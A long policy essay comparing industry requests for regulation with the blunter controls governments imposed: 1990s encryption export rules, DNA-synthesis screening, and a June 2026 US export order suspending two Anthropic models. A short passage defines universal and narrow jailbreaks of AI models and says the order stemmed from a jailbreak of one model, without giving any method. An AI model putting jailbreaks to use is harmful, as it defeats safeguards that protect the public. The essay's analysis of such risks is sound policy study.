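# When Industry Calls for Security Controls and Governments Implement Them Bluntly

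## What it means for a control to be cruder than the one requested

On June 10, 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called for a law that would let the government block the release of unsafe AI models. Two days later, the US Commerce Department put Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, under an export order, and the company switched both off for all customers worldwide.

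Companies sometimes ask governments to restrict dangerous uses of their products, and the resulting restriction can be broader, less discriminating or imposed faster than they had in mind. Something similar happened in the 1990s, when American software makers and the US government bargained over how strong the encryption in exported programs could be. It happened again to makers of custom DNA, who wanted a common rule for checking their orders. The cases are less alike than one-line summaries suggest.

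A request here means the control that a company or trade group publicly asked for, including its stated scope and safeguards. A blunt measure is a control that is wider, quicker or harder to appeal than the one requested, or that relies on a cruder test. The request has to be public so that the result can be compared with it. Anthropic made its request in two texts. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, sketched the power he wanted the government to have, and Anthropic (2026) set it out provision by provision in a policy framework. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), nothing under serious consideration in Washington at the time went nearly as far.

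Neither term implies that the request caused the measure. A government may adopt a blunt control because a company asked for something, or entirely for its own reasons. A blunt control isn't necessarily a mistake either, since officials who believe they face an emergency may sensibly use a crude legal tool they already have instead of a precise one that Congress has yet to pass. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), describes the June order in roughly these terms and thinks more tailored controls could still follow.

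### Licenses, keys, DNA orders and AI models

An export license is government permission to send a particular item or technology to a particular recipient. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles licensing for most commercial goods, including "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications. According to BIS, relatively few dual-use exports need a license. Whether an export needs one depends on what the item can do, where it is going, who will use it and for what.

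The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally imposes a license requirement by publishing a rule, but it can also write privately to tell one company that it now needs a license. Export lawyers call this an "is-informed letter". According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to American firms selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before a broader public rule. The Anthropic order was also an is-informed letter. A license requirement can amount to a ban in practice. Under the BIS regulation that Commerce cited in June 2026, officials review applications with a presumption of denial.

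US law treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, even if nothing crosses a border. This is called a deemed export. For example, if a company lets a Canadian engineer on a work visa read controlled designs in California, this counts as an export to Canada. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* states that the rule does not apply to naturalized US citizens or US permanent residents.

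Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is in effect a very large number, and its length is measured in binary digits, or bits. Each added bit doubles the work of trying every key. A machine that tests a billion keys a second could try all of the roughly 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys in about 18 minutes. It would need more than two years to try every 56-bit key and several hundred billion times the age of the universe to try every 128-bit key.

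Key recovery, or key escrow, is a design in which a third party can obtain the key to encrypted data, for instance on a court order. It gives the police access to the data without shortening the key, but every user then has to trust the third party.

A gene synthesis company makes DNA to order from sequences that customers send. In gene synthesis screening, the company compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins and checks who the customer is before shipping the DNA. AI companies also have an interest in screening because they fear that their models could help someone design a weapon. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a company page that shares its title with Amodei's essay, recommends screening as one defense against biological attack.

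A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so the models that qualify change as the technology improves, and a law that covers them needs a way to identify them. Anthropic proposed covering models that took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train, but only if the developer earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. In *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), issued on June 2, 2026, President Trump instead left the threshold to the director of the National Security Agency, who is to set it using classified tests of what a model can do in cyberattack and defense.

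A jailbreak is a way of getting an AI model to do what its developer built safeguards to prevent. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) distinguishes universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities, from narrow ones, which extract a little in specific circumstances. Anthropic expects that no developer can currently rule out narrow jailbreaks. The main factual dispute behind the June order was over how serious one jailbreak of Fable 5 was.

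### Five ways to compare a request with what arrived

A control can be cruder than the request in one respect and milder in another, so scope, test, speed, procedure and reversal should be compared separately. The Anthropic case allows the fullest comparison because the company had made a detailed written request.

A control's scope depends on what it stops and whom it applies to. Anthropic asked for government power over models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe in any of four areas: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. Models already in use would be restricted only in extreme cases. Commerce instead required a license before any foreign person, anywhere, could have access to either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these legal grounds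 against every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

The actual effect was even wider. Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones at short notice, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), so the company cut off Americans as well. This is overcompliance, in which a firm stops more activity than a rule forbids because sorting the permitted from the forbidden is too costly or too risky. When firms overcomply, an order's wording alone understates its scope.

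In one way, though, the order was narrower than the request, because it bound a single company, while Anthropic's framework would bind every large developer. Four House members, two from each party, raised this in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asking Lutnick whether other public models had the same capability and whether his department had evaluated them all against the same standard.

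How crude a control is depends on what officials check. Ideally they would check for the danger itself, but that is often slow or beyond their means, so they use a proxy, an easily checked feature that stands in for it. Key length is the classic example. The National Research Council reported in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) that products with 40-bit keys generally moved to the Commerce Department's lighter control regardless of algorithm.

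The June order used nationality as its proxy. Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The regulation he cited concerns a defined set of countries, but his order covered all foreign nationals, a mismatch that Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (2026) calls odd. The order therefore covered a programmer in Toronto as well as a Russian intelligence officer, but not an American criminal.

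Anthropic's request also relied on a proxy, training compute, which is easy to count but only loosely connected to harm. The company conceded that developers may come to train dangerous models with less of it. Under Anthropic's scheme, compute determines which models evaluators must examine, and the examination then informs any decision to block, whereas the order used nationality alone to determine who lost access.

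Criticizing the government for speed alone could be unfair, because Anthropic's own framework allowed fast action in emergencies. The statute Anthropic wanted would give developers six months after enactment to engage an independent evaluator, while the government's order reached the company at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and had both models offline within hours. But if a catastrophe was imminent, the framework would let the agency impose a provisional remedy first and go to court afterward. That remedy would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it, a limit that Lutnick's order lacked.

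The gap is widest in procedure, which covers notice, reasons and appeal. Amodei wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", and the framework listed ways to provide it. The agency would have to sue for a remedy instead of imposing one, and it could act only on listed violations, not on its own view of the risk. It would hold models of equal capability to equal standards, and developers could challenge its decisions through expedited judicial review. Anthropic instead received a letter that named a legal category of danger but, by the company's account, gave no specific details of the concern.

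Much of this resulted from using export controls. In *Administrative procedure* (2024), a section of the U.S. Code, Congress exempted export control decisions from most of the usual federal requirements for public notice, comment and court review. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no other agency had reviewed the order or was required to (S&P Global, 2026). Despite the limits on court review, an Anthropic customer sued, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority.

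Accounts differ on whether Anthropic had warning. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the administration first asked the company to fix the flaw or pull the model and that it refused. If Sacks is right, Anthropic had informal notice but still no hearing or written case to answer.

Finally, how easily a control can be reversed depends on who can lift it, on what conditions, and how long that takes. The order was to last "until further notice", which meant until BIS sent another letter. The four House members had to ask what criteria would end it and who would decide. On paper, few terms could be worse for a company, but Commerce eased the order for selected American organizations on June 26 and lifted it on June 30, after 18 days. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on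 Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) sets out this sequence.

The encryption controls, which officials applied through published rules, loosened far more slowly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, officials eased the controls on commercial products with key recovery in late 1996 and on 56-bit products generally in 1998. In September 1999 they eased them for keys of any length, after a technical review, for most buyers outside terrorist countries. So the control with weaker safeguards ended sooner. Officials who can impose a restriction by letter can also withdraw and reimpose it by letter, so a company that wants its access to be secure may do better with a rule that takes longer to change.

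### How well the three cases fit

The AI case fits best because Anthropic made a dated, detailed, public request, and within two days the government used a cruder instrument to restrict a model it thought unsafe. The match is still imperfect. Commerce acted under export law, which Anthropic had not asked it to use for this purpose, and ten days earlier the president had specified in his executive order that its section on frontier models did not authorize mandatory licensing of them. Three days after Commerce's order arrived, Rozenshtein compared it with Amodei's essay and thought it was presumably not what Amodei had in mind.

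The encryption case fits the pattern less closely, because the software companies mostly asked for relief from controls and accepted a limit on key length in exchange. The government wanted the restriction. It kept strong encryption on the US Munitions List, the register of military goods, where, according to the National Research Council, exporters generally needed a separate license for each transaction. As in the other cases, companies had accepted a crude test that stayed in place after it stopped being useful to them.

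The DNA makers asked for a common rule for their industry but got a weaker, partial one. It worked through conditions on federal funding, and the government suspended it in 2025. Its test was cruder than the one requested because the source of research funding is a poor guide to how dangerous a DNA sequence is. Its scope was too narrow, the opposite of the error in the Anthropic order.

| Case | Who asked | For what | What arrived |
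|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption exports, 1990s | US software companies | Relief from export controls, with a cap on key length as part of the bargain | Lighter control for products with 40-bit keys; individual licenses as the general rule for strong encryption |
| Custom DNA orders | Makers of synthetic DNA | One screening rule for the whole industry | A partial rule that worked through federal funding, suspended in 2025 |
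| AI models, June 2026 | Anthropic | A legal power to block unsafe models after independent testing, with court review | A letter requiring a license for any foreign person's access to two Anthropic models, lifted after 18 days |

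## Why companies ask for controls and why governments deliver cruder ones

A company that asks the government to restrict its own industry may fear what the industry makes, expect to profit from the restriction, or both. Different motives should produce different requests, so the timing and wording of a request, and which firms it would burden, give some evidence of the motive. The motive also matters to officials, who must decide how far to trust a warning from a company with products to sell.

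### What a company might want from a control

The simplest motive is a belief that the technology is dangerous. People who build a technology often see what it can do before anyone else, and some conclude that their own industry needs restraining. A company acting on that belief should accept controls that cost it money and keep asking for them even when that is unpopular. It should care more about whether a control works than about which firms it burdens. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal partly meets this standard because it would have given officials power over Anthropic's own models. But a company that only wanted to look responsible might have proposed much the same thing. In Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), the Chinese scholars Yao Xu and Guo Borui argue that Anthropic's emphasis on risk also helped it show investors, ahead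 of a possible stock market listing, that it could manage risk well.

Precautions cost money, so a firm that takes them alone can lose business to one that doesn't. A custom DNA maker that screens its orders, for example, pays for staff and software and turns some customers away. Those customers can go to a maker that doesn't screen, which then has lower costs and receives the orders that most needed checking. A rule that applied to every maker would address both the cost disadvantage and the unchecked orders, so the careful firm has a commercial and a safety reason to want one. Companies with this motive can be expected to do most of what they ask the government to require already, and to object most strongly to a rule that leaves some competitors out.

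Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, describe a more defensive calculation. In their model, consumers who want stricter regulation must first spend resources on organizing. If firms restrain themselves enough beforehand, consumers have too little to gain from a political fight to start one, and the firms avoid a harsher rule. The economists tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals, using growth in the membership of conservation groups as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely. Firms reduced their releases as the threat rose. Membership is an indirect measure, since a growing conservation movement may also press firms in other ways, such as through customers and employees.

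*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* also supports this explanation. In its experiments, fairly modest voluntary programs by firms made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek much harsher environmental rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. A company with this motive would make a mild request, or start a voluntary scheme, when a stricter law looked likely. The motive explains little about Anthropic, which asked for more than anyone in Washington was seriously considering. It fits the software makers of the 1990s better, because strict controls already bound them and a cap on key length was one of the conditions for loosening those controls.

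The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman named a more aggressive motive in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the market price rises by more than its cost per unit does. This can happen when the rule adds most to the costs of the smaller competitors that hold the price down.

A safety rule with a fixed cost can benefit a large firm by driving out smaller competitors, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a rule requires every developer, large or small, to run a testing and audit program costing $20 million a year. That is 0.2% of revenue for a firm with $10 billion in annual sales and 20% for a firm with $100 million. If both earned a 15% margin before the rule, the large firm's margin falls to 14.8% and the small firm's to -5%. If the small firm then leaves the market and the large one can raise its prices by 1% without losing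 customers, the large firm collects another $100 million a year, five times what the program costs it. Any price rise above 0.2% would leave it better off than before the rule.

The Fudan University scholars apply this reasoning to Anthropic. They argue that a legal requirement to test would cost the company little because it already pays for adversarial testing and compliance reviews, while startups, university laboratories and open-source developers would struggle with the expense. The argument is sound for a rule without exemptions, but the revenue and spending thresholds in Anthropic's written framework would spare most small developers. In the example, the firm with $100 million in revenue would then pay nothing. A firm that had just crossed the $500 million revenue line would pay 4%, twenty times the large firm's share, so the largest companies would keep some advantage over middle-sized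 rivals, but not over university laboratories.

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries seek regulation and generally shape it to their own benefit, because a few firms that each stand to gain a great deal will organize, while millions of customers who each lose a little will not. He expected industries to want, among other things, control over who may enter their markets. Economists call the result regulatory capture, and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of pursuing it. A company with this motive would likely ask for rules that keep newcomers out, and an agency it had captured would likely treat it gently. The June order was not gentle, which is evidence against Anthropic having captured Commerce, but not against its having tried to capture a regulator.

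*Bootleggers and Baptists*, a 1983 essay by the economist Bruce Yandle, is the best-known account of how sincere and self-interested motives combine. Yandle began reviewing proposed federal regulations in 1976 and expected industry to welcome his efforts to make them cheaper. To his surprise, company representatives sometimes worried that he would succeed in removing costly rules. The title refers to laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays, which Baptists support for moral reasons and bootleggers support because the closures send them customers. A rule with both kinds of support is hard to repeal because someone made political sacrifices to get it and someone now depends on it.

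An AI company that warns of catastrophe and sells safety-tested models can be both bootlegger and Baptist. This overlap makes the theory a weak guide to motive, because almost every rule benefits somebody, and finding the beneficiary doesn't show that the benefit was the reason for the rule. Yandle called the original theory crude in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, though others had by then used it to explain policies ranging from antitrust law to the North American Free Trade Agreement. The theory works better as a prediction about coalitions, namely that officials will find it easiest to act where a moral argument and a commercial interest favor the same rule.

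### Anthropic's campaign for chip controls

Anthropic had asked for export controls well before June 2026, but on other companies' products. Developers train and run AI models on specialized chips, many of them designed by the American company Nvidia. Controls on selling those chips abroad cost the chipmakers revenue. Anthropic buys computing power and doesn't sell chips, so its support for these controls is a useful case for the theories of why companies ask for controls.

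The most ambitious of these controls was the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. According to Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), the rule had three tiers, with few restrictions on close allies, limits on what most other countries could buy, and strict controls on adversaries. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that it also covered the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how simple restrictions on China and a few other countries had become a system for deciding who could import advanced chips, how many, where they could install them and how they had to secure them.

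Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia, Microsoft, Oracle and other companies had tried and failed to stop the rule, and that Nvidia earned more from chip sales abroad than at home, with 17% of its revenue coming from China. Nvidia called the rule a "200+ page regulatory morass" that officials had drafted in secret. It objected that the rule would control technology already found in ordinary gaming computers and would do nothing for American security. Oracle (2025), which rents out computing power, called the rule incomprehensible and unworkable but said that American industry did not oppose greater export controls in this area.

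Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (RIN 0694-AJ90)* (2025), sent to the Commerce Department on April 29, took the opposite side. The company asked officials to keep the rule, leave it in force while they made any changes, and tighten it. Buyers in the middle tier could order up to about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a license. Anthropic wanted a lower limit because smugglers could place many orders just under the existing one. But it also wanted to let middle-tier countries buy more if their governments signed agreements to prevent smuggling, and it asked for more money for BIS to enforce the rules.

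Anthropic's central argument was that Chinese buyers could evade controls aimed at China alone by setting up shell companies in third countries, ordering chips there and shipping them on. It therefore considered a worldwide license requirement crucial. Some of its evidence was good. Prosecutors in Singapore alleged that local firms had taken part in a $390 million scheme to send servers with Nvidia chips to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Other examples were weaker. One smuggling operation moved 53,000 chips worth $12 million, or about $226 each. An H100 cost roughly $23,500 by Anthropic's own figures, so these can't have been the chips the rule was mainly about.

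Anthropic also mentioned smugglers who hid processors in a false pregnancy belly and others who packed graphics chips with live lobsters. Nvidia accused the company of telling "tall tales", according to Fortune. Both stories had appeared in the press, but the report Anthropic cited for the false belly was about more than 200 Intel processors made for ordinary personal computers.

Several motives could explain the campaign. Anthropic wrote that the first nation to build very powerful AI, perhaps by 2027, would gain a decisive strategic advantage, and someone who believed that would want to keep chips from China whatever the effect on Nvidia's sales. But the same policy would also slow Chinese competitors, and it could leave more chips for American buyers when, by Anthropic's account, a supply shortage was holding American laboratories back. Either sincere concern or self-interest would lead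 Anthropic to support the rule. Because the burden fell mostly on others, Anthropic's support is weaker evidence of its motives than the June 2026 proposal is.

The comment complicates this because Anthropic also recommended "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights", which are central to its own product. But Anthropic doesn't publish its weights, and customers use its models over the internet. A restriction on sending weights abroad might limit where the company could run its models, but would not in itself cut off foreign customers. Developers who publish their weights would have more to lose from broad controls if regulators extended them to published models. In July 2026 Amodei denied that Anthropic had lobbied for a ban on open-weight models, according to *Anthropic CEO denies seeking open-weights ban, outlines national security priorities* (Chen, 2026).

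The Diffusion Rule never took practical effect. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told enforcement officers to ignore it. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS gave reasons close to Nvidia's, saying that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies, and offended dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier. BIS promised a formal repeal and a replacement without saying when. The repeal came only in November 2026 (Gayed, 2026, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*).

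Anthropic kept asking for export controls. When the White House published its plan for AI in July 2025, Anthropic welcomed much of it but still called strict export controls a crucial next step. In September 2026, three months after an export order had shut off its own models, Anthropic left the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include Google, Nvidia and OpenAI. *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026) reports that the group had urged Congress to strip three export control bills from the annual defense bill. Anthropic supported all three. One would give Congress time to review licenses for sensitive chip exports to adversary countries, another would make companies track their chips, and the third would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

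Anthropic's continued support for export controls is what one would expect if it believed in the danger. Leaving a trade group and quarreling with its members has drawbacks, and the June order had given the company an obvious excuse to back away from the controls. But the bills still put most of their direct cost on chipmakers and equipment makers, so a company motivated mainly by competition would also have had no reason to change its position.

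### Why officials reach for the cruder tool

Yandle's essay also explains why regulators so often prefer crude rules. He came to think that they were minimizing their own costs, having first believed that they were trying to regulate at the lowest cost and kept making odd mistakes. A simple rule that applies to everybody looks fair, is easier to monitor, and leaves officials fewer decisions to get wrong. One of his examples is a requirement that petrochemical plants cut emissions by the same percentage at every stack. A target for the whole plant would have achieved the same reduction much more cheaply, but each plant's managers would have decided where to cut. Regulators also have to consider legislators, who notice when a decision hurts an industry at home.

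Officials have even fewer options when they must use powers that Congress has already given them. The Diffusion Rule might have provided a suitable tool by placing the weights of advanced models in their own category on the Commerce Department's control list, but the administration dropped it. Harvard Law Review points out that Commerce therefore had no such category to use against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. It relied instead on the military-intelligence regulation and a statutory provision that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

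Officials can also use existing export controls for purposes beyond the one Congress had in mind. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael, a Pentagon official, said in October 2026 that the controls could rein in AI laboratories, a wider purpose than keeping technology out of foreign hands.

Officials also favor tests they can check from a desk. The measure that repealed the Diffusion Rule in November 2026 relies on two, location and headquarters. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. It exempts buyers with an American parent company, subject to reporting. A second provision covers data centers that provide significant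 computing power to companies with headquarters in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop firms from getting around existing controls by using chips remotely. Neither test covers what a buyer does with the chips. A Malaysian university therefore needs a license when the local subsidiary of an American company may not, even if the university is the safer customer.

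Finer distinctions would make a rule longer, which also draws complaints. The Diffusion Rule used tiers, caps, security conditions and exemptions for small orders to try to separate risky sales from harmless ones. The companies that had to comply called it a morass, and Oracle called it "incomprehensible". The administration that threw out the rule then restricted two AI models with a letter that was easy to follow.

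The two measures differed in form but rested on similar reasoning. In 2025 Anthropic had argued, about another company's product, that a control on China alone would fail because adversaries could buy through third countries, so the license requirement had to cover the world. In 2026 Commerce applied the same logic to Anthropic's own models and covered every foreign person. Fear of diversion leads governments to broaden almost any control, though the Diffusion Rule at least distinguished between allies and adversaries, and companies could read it in advance and comment on it.

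The political scientist Denise van der Kamp calls the extreme version of this behavior "blunt force regulation" in *Clean Air at What Cost?*, which studies it in China's campaign against pollution. In this kind of regulation, the state applies one restriction to everyone, including firms that obey the law. It uses severe coercion to get immediate results, and it acts suddenly, without explaining why it chose a particular target.

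Her opening case is the city of Linyi in Shandong Province. In February 2015 the environment ministry in Beijing summoned the mayor after inspectors found serious violations at 13 of the city's 15 largest companies. Five days later the city ordered 57 of its largest factories to stop production. At midnight it cut the electricity to an entire industrial park, although inspectors had confirmed that some of the factories complied with the law. Over the following weeks it told 412 more to cut output. An official later estimated that the measures had eliminated 60,000 jobs and led to about $15 billion in loan defaults. Fine particles in the air fell by 25% between January and May.

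Van der Kamp's explanation for this is that leaders in Beijing could not rely on local officials to enforce detailed standards. She does not think a shortage of money or equipment adequately explains it, because China had installed continuous emissions monitors in all its major industrial sources of pollution. A leader can see at once whether a factory has closed, but it is much harder to tell whether local regulators are enforcing emissions standards correctly. Closures also clean the air faster than new standards do, so Beijing needs to check only once whether a city has obeyed.

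This explanation only partly applies to the American cases. Commerce dealt with Anthropic directly and had no mayors to discipline, and Anthropic could sue, hire lobbyists and talk to the press in a way that a factory owner in Linyi could not. But a control whose success officials can see has the same advantage in the American cases. BIS could tell within minutes whether Fable 5 was offline, but it could not have checked as easily whether Anthropic was correctly separating Russian intelligence officers from Canadian programmers, or whether a repaired safeguard would hold against the next attacker.

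Testing would answer some of these questions, but it takes time. When Commerce acted in June 2026, the National Security Agency had had ten days to prepare the classified tests the president wanted. Officials who believe a model is helping an enemy today will not wait for a test that may be ready in the autumn.

Officials also expect more blame for allowing something harmful than for delaying something useful. This has been studied longest in drug approval. Newspapers print the names of people harmed by a bad drug, but hardly anyone can identify the people who died because a good drug arrived late. Frances Kelsey, the Food and Drug Administration's most famous reviewer, earned her reputation by refusing to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, most of them in Europe. President Kennedy gave her an award in 1962. She was right to refuse,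 and the award also showed later reviewers that keeping a harmful drug off the market could bring recognition.

Congress responded to thalidomide that year by requiring drug companies to prove that new drugs worked. The economist Sam Peltzman, in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), estimated that the law had cut the flow of new drugs by more than half and had cost patients more than it saved them. But in 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain and found that drug research had become less productive in both countries. The drop was larger in America, which suggests that the law caused only part of the decline there.

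The bias toward caution can also change. During the AIDS epidemic, patients who knew which experimental drugs they were waiting for protested at the agency's headquarters, and it sped up its review of treatments for life-threatening illnesses. People who know what a restriction has taken from them can put pressure on officials. AI models differ from unapproved drugs here, because customers were already using Fable 5 when it disappeared and knew at once what they had lost.

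### The officials' choice in numbers

A small model shows how these pressures combine. Its figures are invented, and only their proportions matter. Suppose a disaster would bring the responsible officials a loss of 100 units in blame, lost careers and regret. A blunt ban brings them a loss of 5, mostly from complaints, and removes the danger completely. A narrow rule brings a loss of 1 but removes only half of the danger. If the chance of disaster is 1%, doing nothing has an expected loss of 1. The narrow rule has an expected loss of 1.5, made up of 1 from the rule itself and 1% of the 50 it fails to prevent. The ban has a loss of 5. Officials do nothing because that has the smallest expected loss.

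Then a company that knows the technology well issues a warning, and officials come to believe the chance is 10%. The expected loss is now 10 if they do nothing, 6 with the narrow rule and still 5 with the ban, so the ban has become the choice with the lowest expected loss.

| Situation | No action | Narrow rule | Blunt ban | Officials choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster 1% | 1 | 1.5 | 5 | No action |
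| Chance rises to 10% after the warning | 10 | 6 | 5 | Blunt ban |
| Chance 10%, better tests | 10 | 3 | 5 | Narrow rule |

The last row shows what happens if better tests cut the share of the danger that the narrow rule misses from half to a fifth. At a 10% chance of disaster, the narrow rule's expected loss falls to 3, and officials prefer it to the ban. The warning had changed only their estimate of the danger. When officials can't target the danger precisely, a more alarming warning makes a ban more attractive.

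With the original figures, officials do nothing while the chance is below 2%, choose the narrow rule between 2% and 8%, and choose the ban above 8%. A company that wants a narrow rule would therefore do best with a moderately worrying message, which is uncomfortable if it believes the danger is greater. With the better tests, officials don't choose the ban until the chance passes 20%, so a company that helps them test can be franker about the danger without prompting a ban.

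Anthropic did ask for some of the means to implement controls, requesting more money for BIS in 2025 and independent evaluators in 2026. But the evaluators were to work under a law that Congress had not passed, so Commerce could act on the warning immediately but could not use the evaluators.

Blame affects how officials count the cost of the ban. They count it as 5 because they hear some complaints, but they don't lose the sales, research or working time that the ban destroys. Suppose the full cost to everyone is 20 for the ban and 2 for the narrow rule, while the disaster still costs 100. At a 10% chance of disaster and with the original tests, the expected losses to society are 10 for doing nothing, 7 for the narrow rule and 20 for the ban. The public would be best off with the narrow rule, and worse off under the ban than if officials had done nothing. Officials who are neither foolish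 nor malicious still choose the ban because other people bear three-quarters of its cost.

In the model, banning a product before testing it can make sense, as long as the ban ends. Suppose the cost of 5 covers a year-long ban, and a reliable test takes one month. Officials could ban the product for that month and continue only if the test confirms the danger. The first month costs about 0.4, and a 10% chance of needing the other eleven months adds just under 0.5, for a total of about 0.9. That is lower than the cost of every other option, including the narrow rule with better tests. This result depends on a reliable test and on officials who will lift the ban when the test finds nothing. They may hesitate, because the person who lifts a ban is blamed if disaster follows. An automatic expiry date, like the one in Anthropic's framework, leaves less of that decision to them.

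The model assumes that the ban removes all the danger, which often makes the ban look better than it is. At a 10% chance of disaster and with the original tests, the ban loses its advantage over the narrow rule if a tenth of the danger remains. Anthropic said in June that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the capability that worried the government. If that was right, a ban on one company's models left far more than a tenth of the danger in place. Rules based on key length or funding have the same weakness, since foreign programmers can write strong encryption and a privately funded customer can order DNA.

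Officials also do not calculate expected losses. They rarely have a probability to use, and a company's warning may not raise their estimate from 1% to 10%, or at all, if they suspect that the company wants to burden its rivals. How much a ban harms the officials behind it also depends on the target. Nvidia, with large foreign sales and powerful allies, could make a restriction painful for them in a way that a small firm could not. The model also assumes that officials want only to avoid disaster. If some of them also want leverage over a company, a ban benefits them and they will choose it at a lower level of danger. To outsiders, that choice would look the same as one made out of fear.

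Blunt enforcement can also discourage companies from cooperating. Van der Kamp met a factory owner in southern China who had survived a crackdown on his industry and refused to move to an officially approved, cleaner industrial park. He saw no reason to pay higher rent when he doubted that the move would satisfy the authorities, since compliance had not protected firms before. An AI company that expects a ban to follow a warning has a similar reason to keep its worries to itself, and officials would then have to estimate the danger without the people who know most about it.

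## How a negotiated key length became a lasting limit on exported encryption

For most of the twentieth century, soldiers, spies and bankers were the main users of encryption, and American law treated it as a weapon. Until 1983, anyone exporting an encryption product needed an individual license from the State Department, which runs the US Munitions List. The controls mainly served the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and can read them more easily when they are not encrypted. The National Research Council reviewed the policy in the mid-1990s and concluded that officials wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption, which they did not expect to prevent forever, and to learn about and influence what American companies were building.

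By the early 1990s the makers of ordinary office software wanted to put encryption in their programs. According to Reason's *Code Words* (1992), these firms made more than half their sales abroad, and the NSA had used the munitions rules to block exports even of antivirus software. The companies wanted to sell one strong product everywhere. The National Research Council found that writing a second version with a shorter key cost little, and that the expense came from marketing, supporting and maintaining two products. Large customers also wanted the same program in all their offices, and they saw the export version as a weakened form of the normal domestic one.

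The export rules for a product depended on which list it was on. If it was on the Munitions List, officials could take as long as they liked, refuse on grounds as general as the national interest and keep their reasons secret, and the company could not challenge the decision in court. If it was on the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods, officials had 120 days to decide and could refuse only on a few permitted grounds, and a judge could review the decision. Officials reviewed a product on the Commerce list only once, after which the company could generally sell it without asking again.

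Officials also read the munitions rules broadly. They claimed control over programs that contained no encryption if a customer could plug some in, although the regulations never mentioned such products. Until 1996, an American who took encryption software abroad on a laptop for personal use needed a temporary export license. The Clinton administration promised in February 1994 to drop that requirement but took two years to do so.

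### The agreement of July 1992

Representative Mel Levine, a California Democrat, introduced a bill that would have allowed the export of any encryption program already on commercial sale. The NSA then reached a compromise with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, on July 17, 1992. Under the deal, a mass-market program would move automatically to the Commerce list if it used a 40-bit key with RC2 or RC4, two ciphers that the firm RSA Data Security licensed.

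The technical conditions closed obvious loopholes by prohibiting programs from running the same data through one cipher and then the other, and from letting users lengthen the key. To check compliance, the State Department sent the company sample data and a random key. The company encrypted the data with its product and returned the result. The product qualified if the result matched the known answer.

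The companies benefited because a predictable test replaced a secret judgment, but they had to accept a limit on key length. Garfinkel, in *NSA allows encryption*, reported that the NSA would accept at most 40 bits. The State Department would still refuse to allow the export of mass-market software with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the government's own 56-bit cipher.

People who understood the mathematics objected at once. One policy analyst told Garfinkel that the short keys would "promulgate a false sense of security." Eugene Spafford, a computer security expert at Purdue University, inferred that the NSA either wanted encryption to be difficult and expensive to use or already knew how to break this kind. Garfinkel estimated that a computer running 100 million instructions a second would take a year to break one message. An executive at the computer maker NeXT calculated from that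 estimate that a few hundred of his company's machines could do it in a day.

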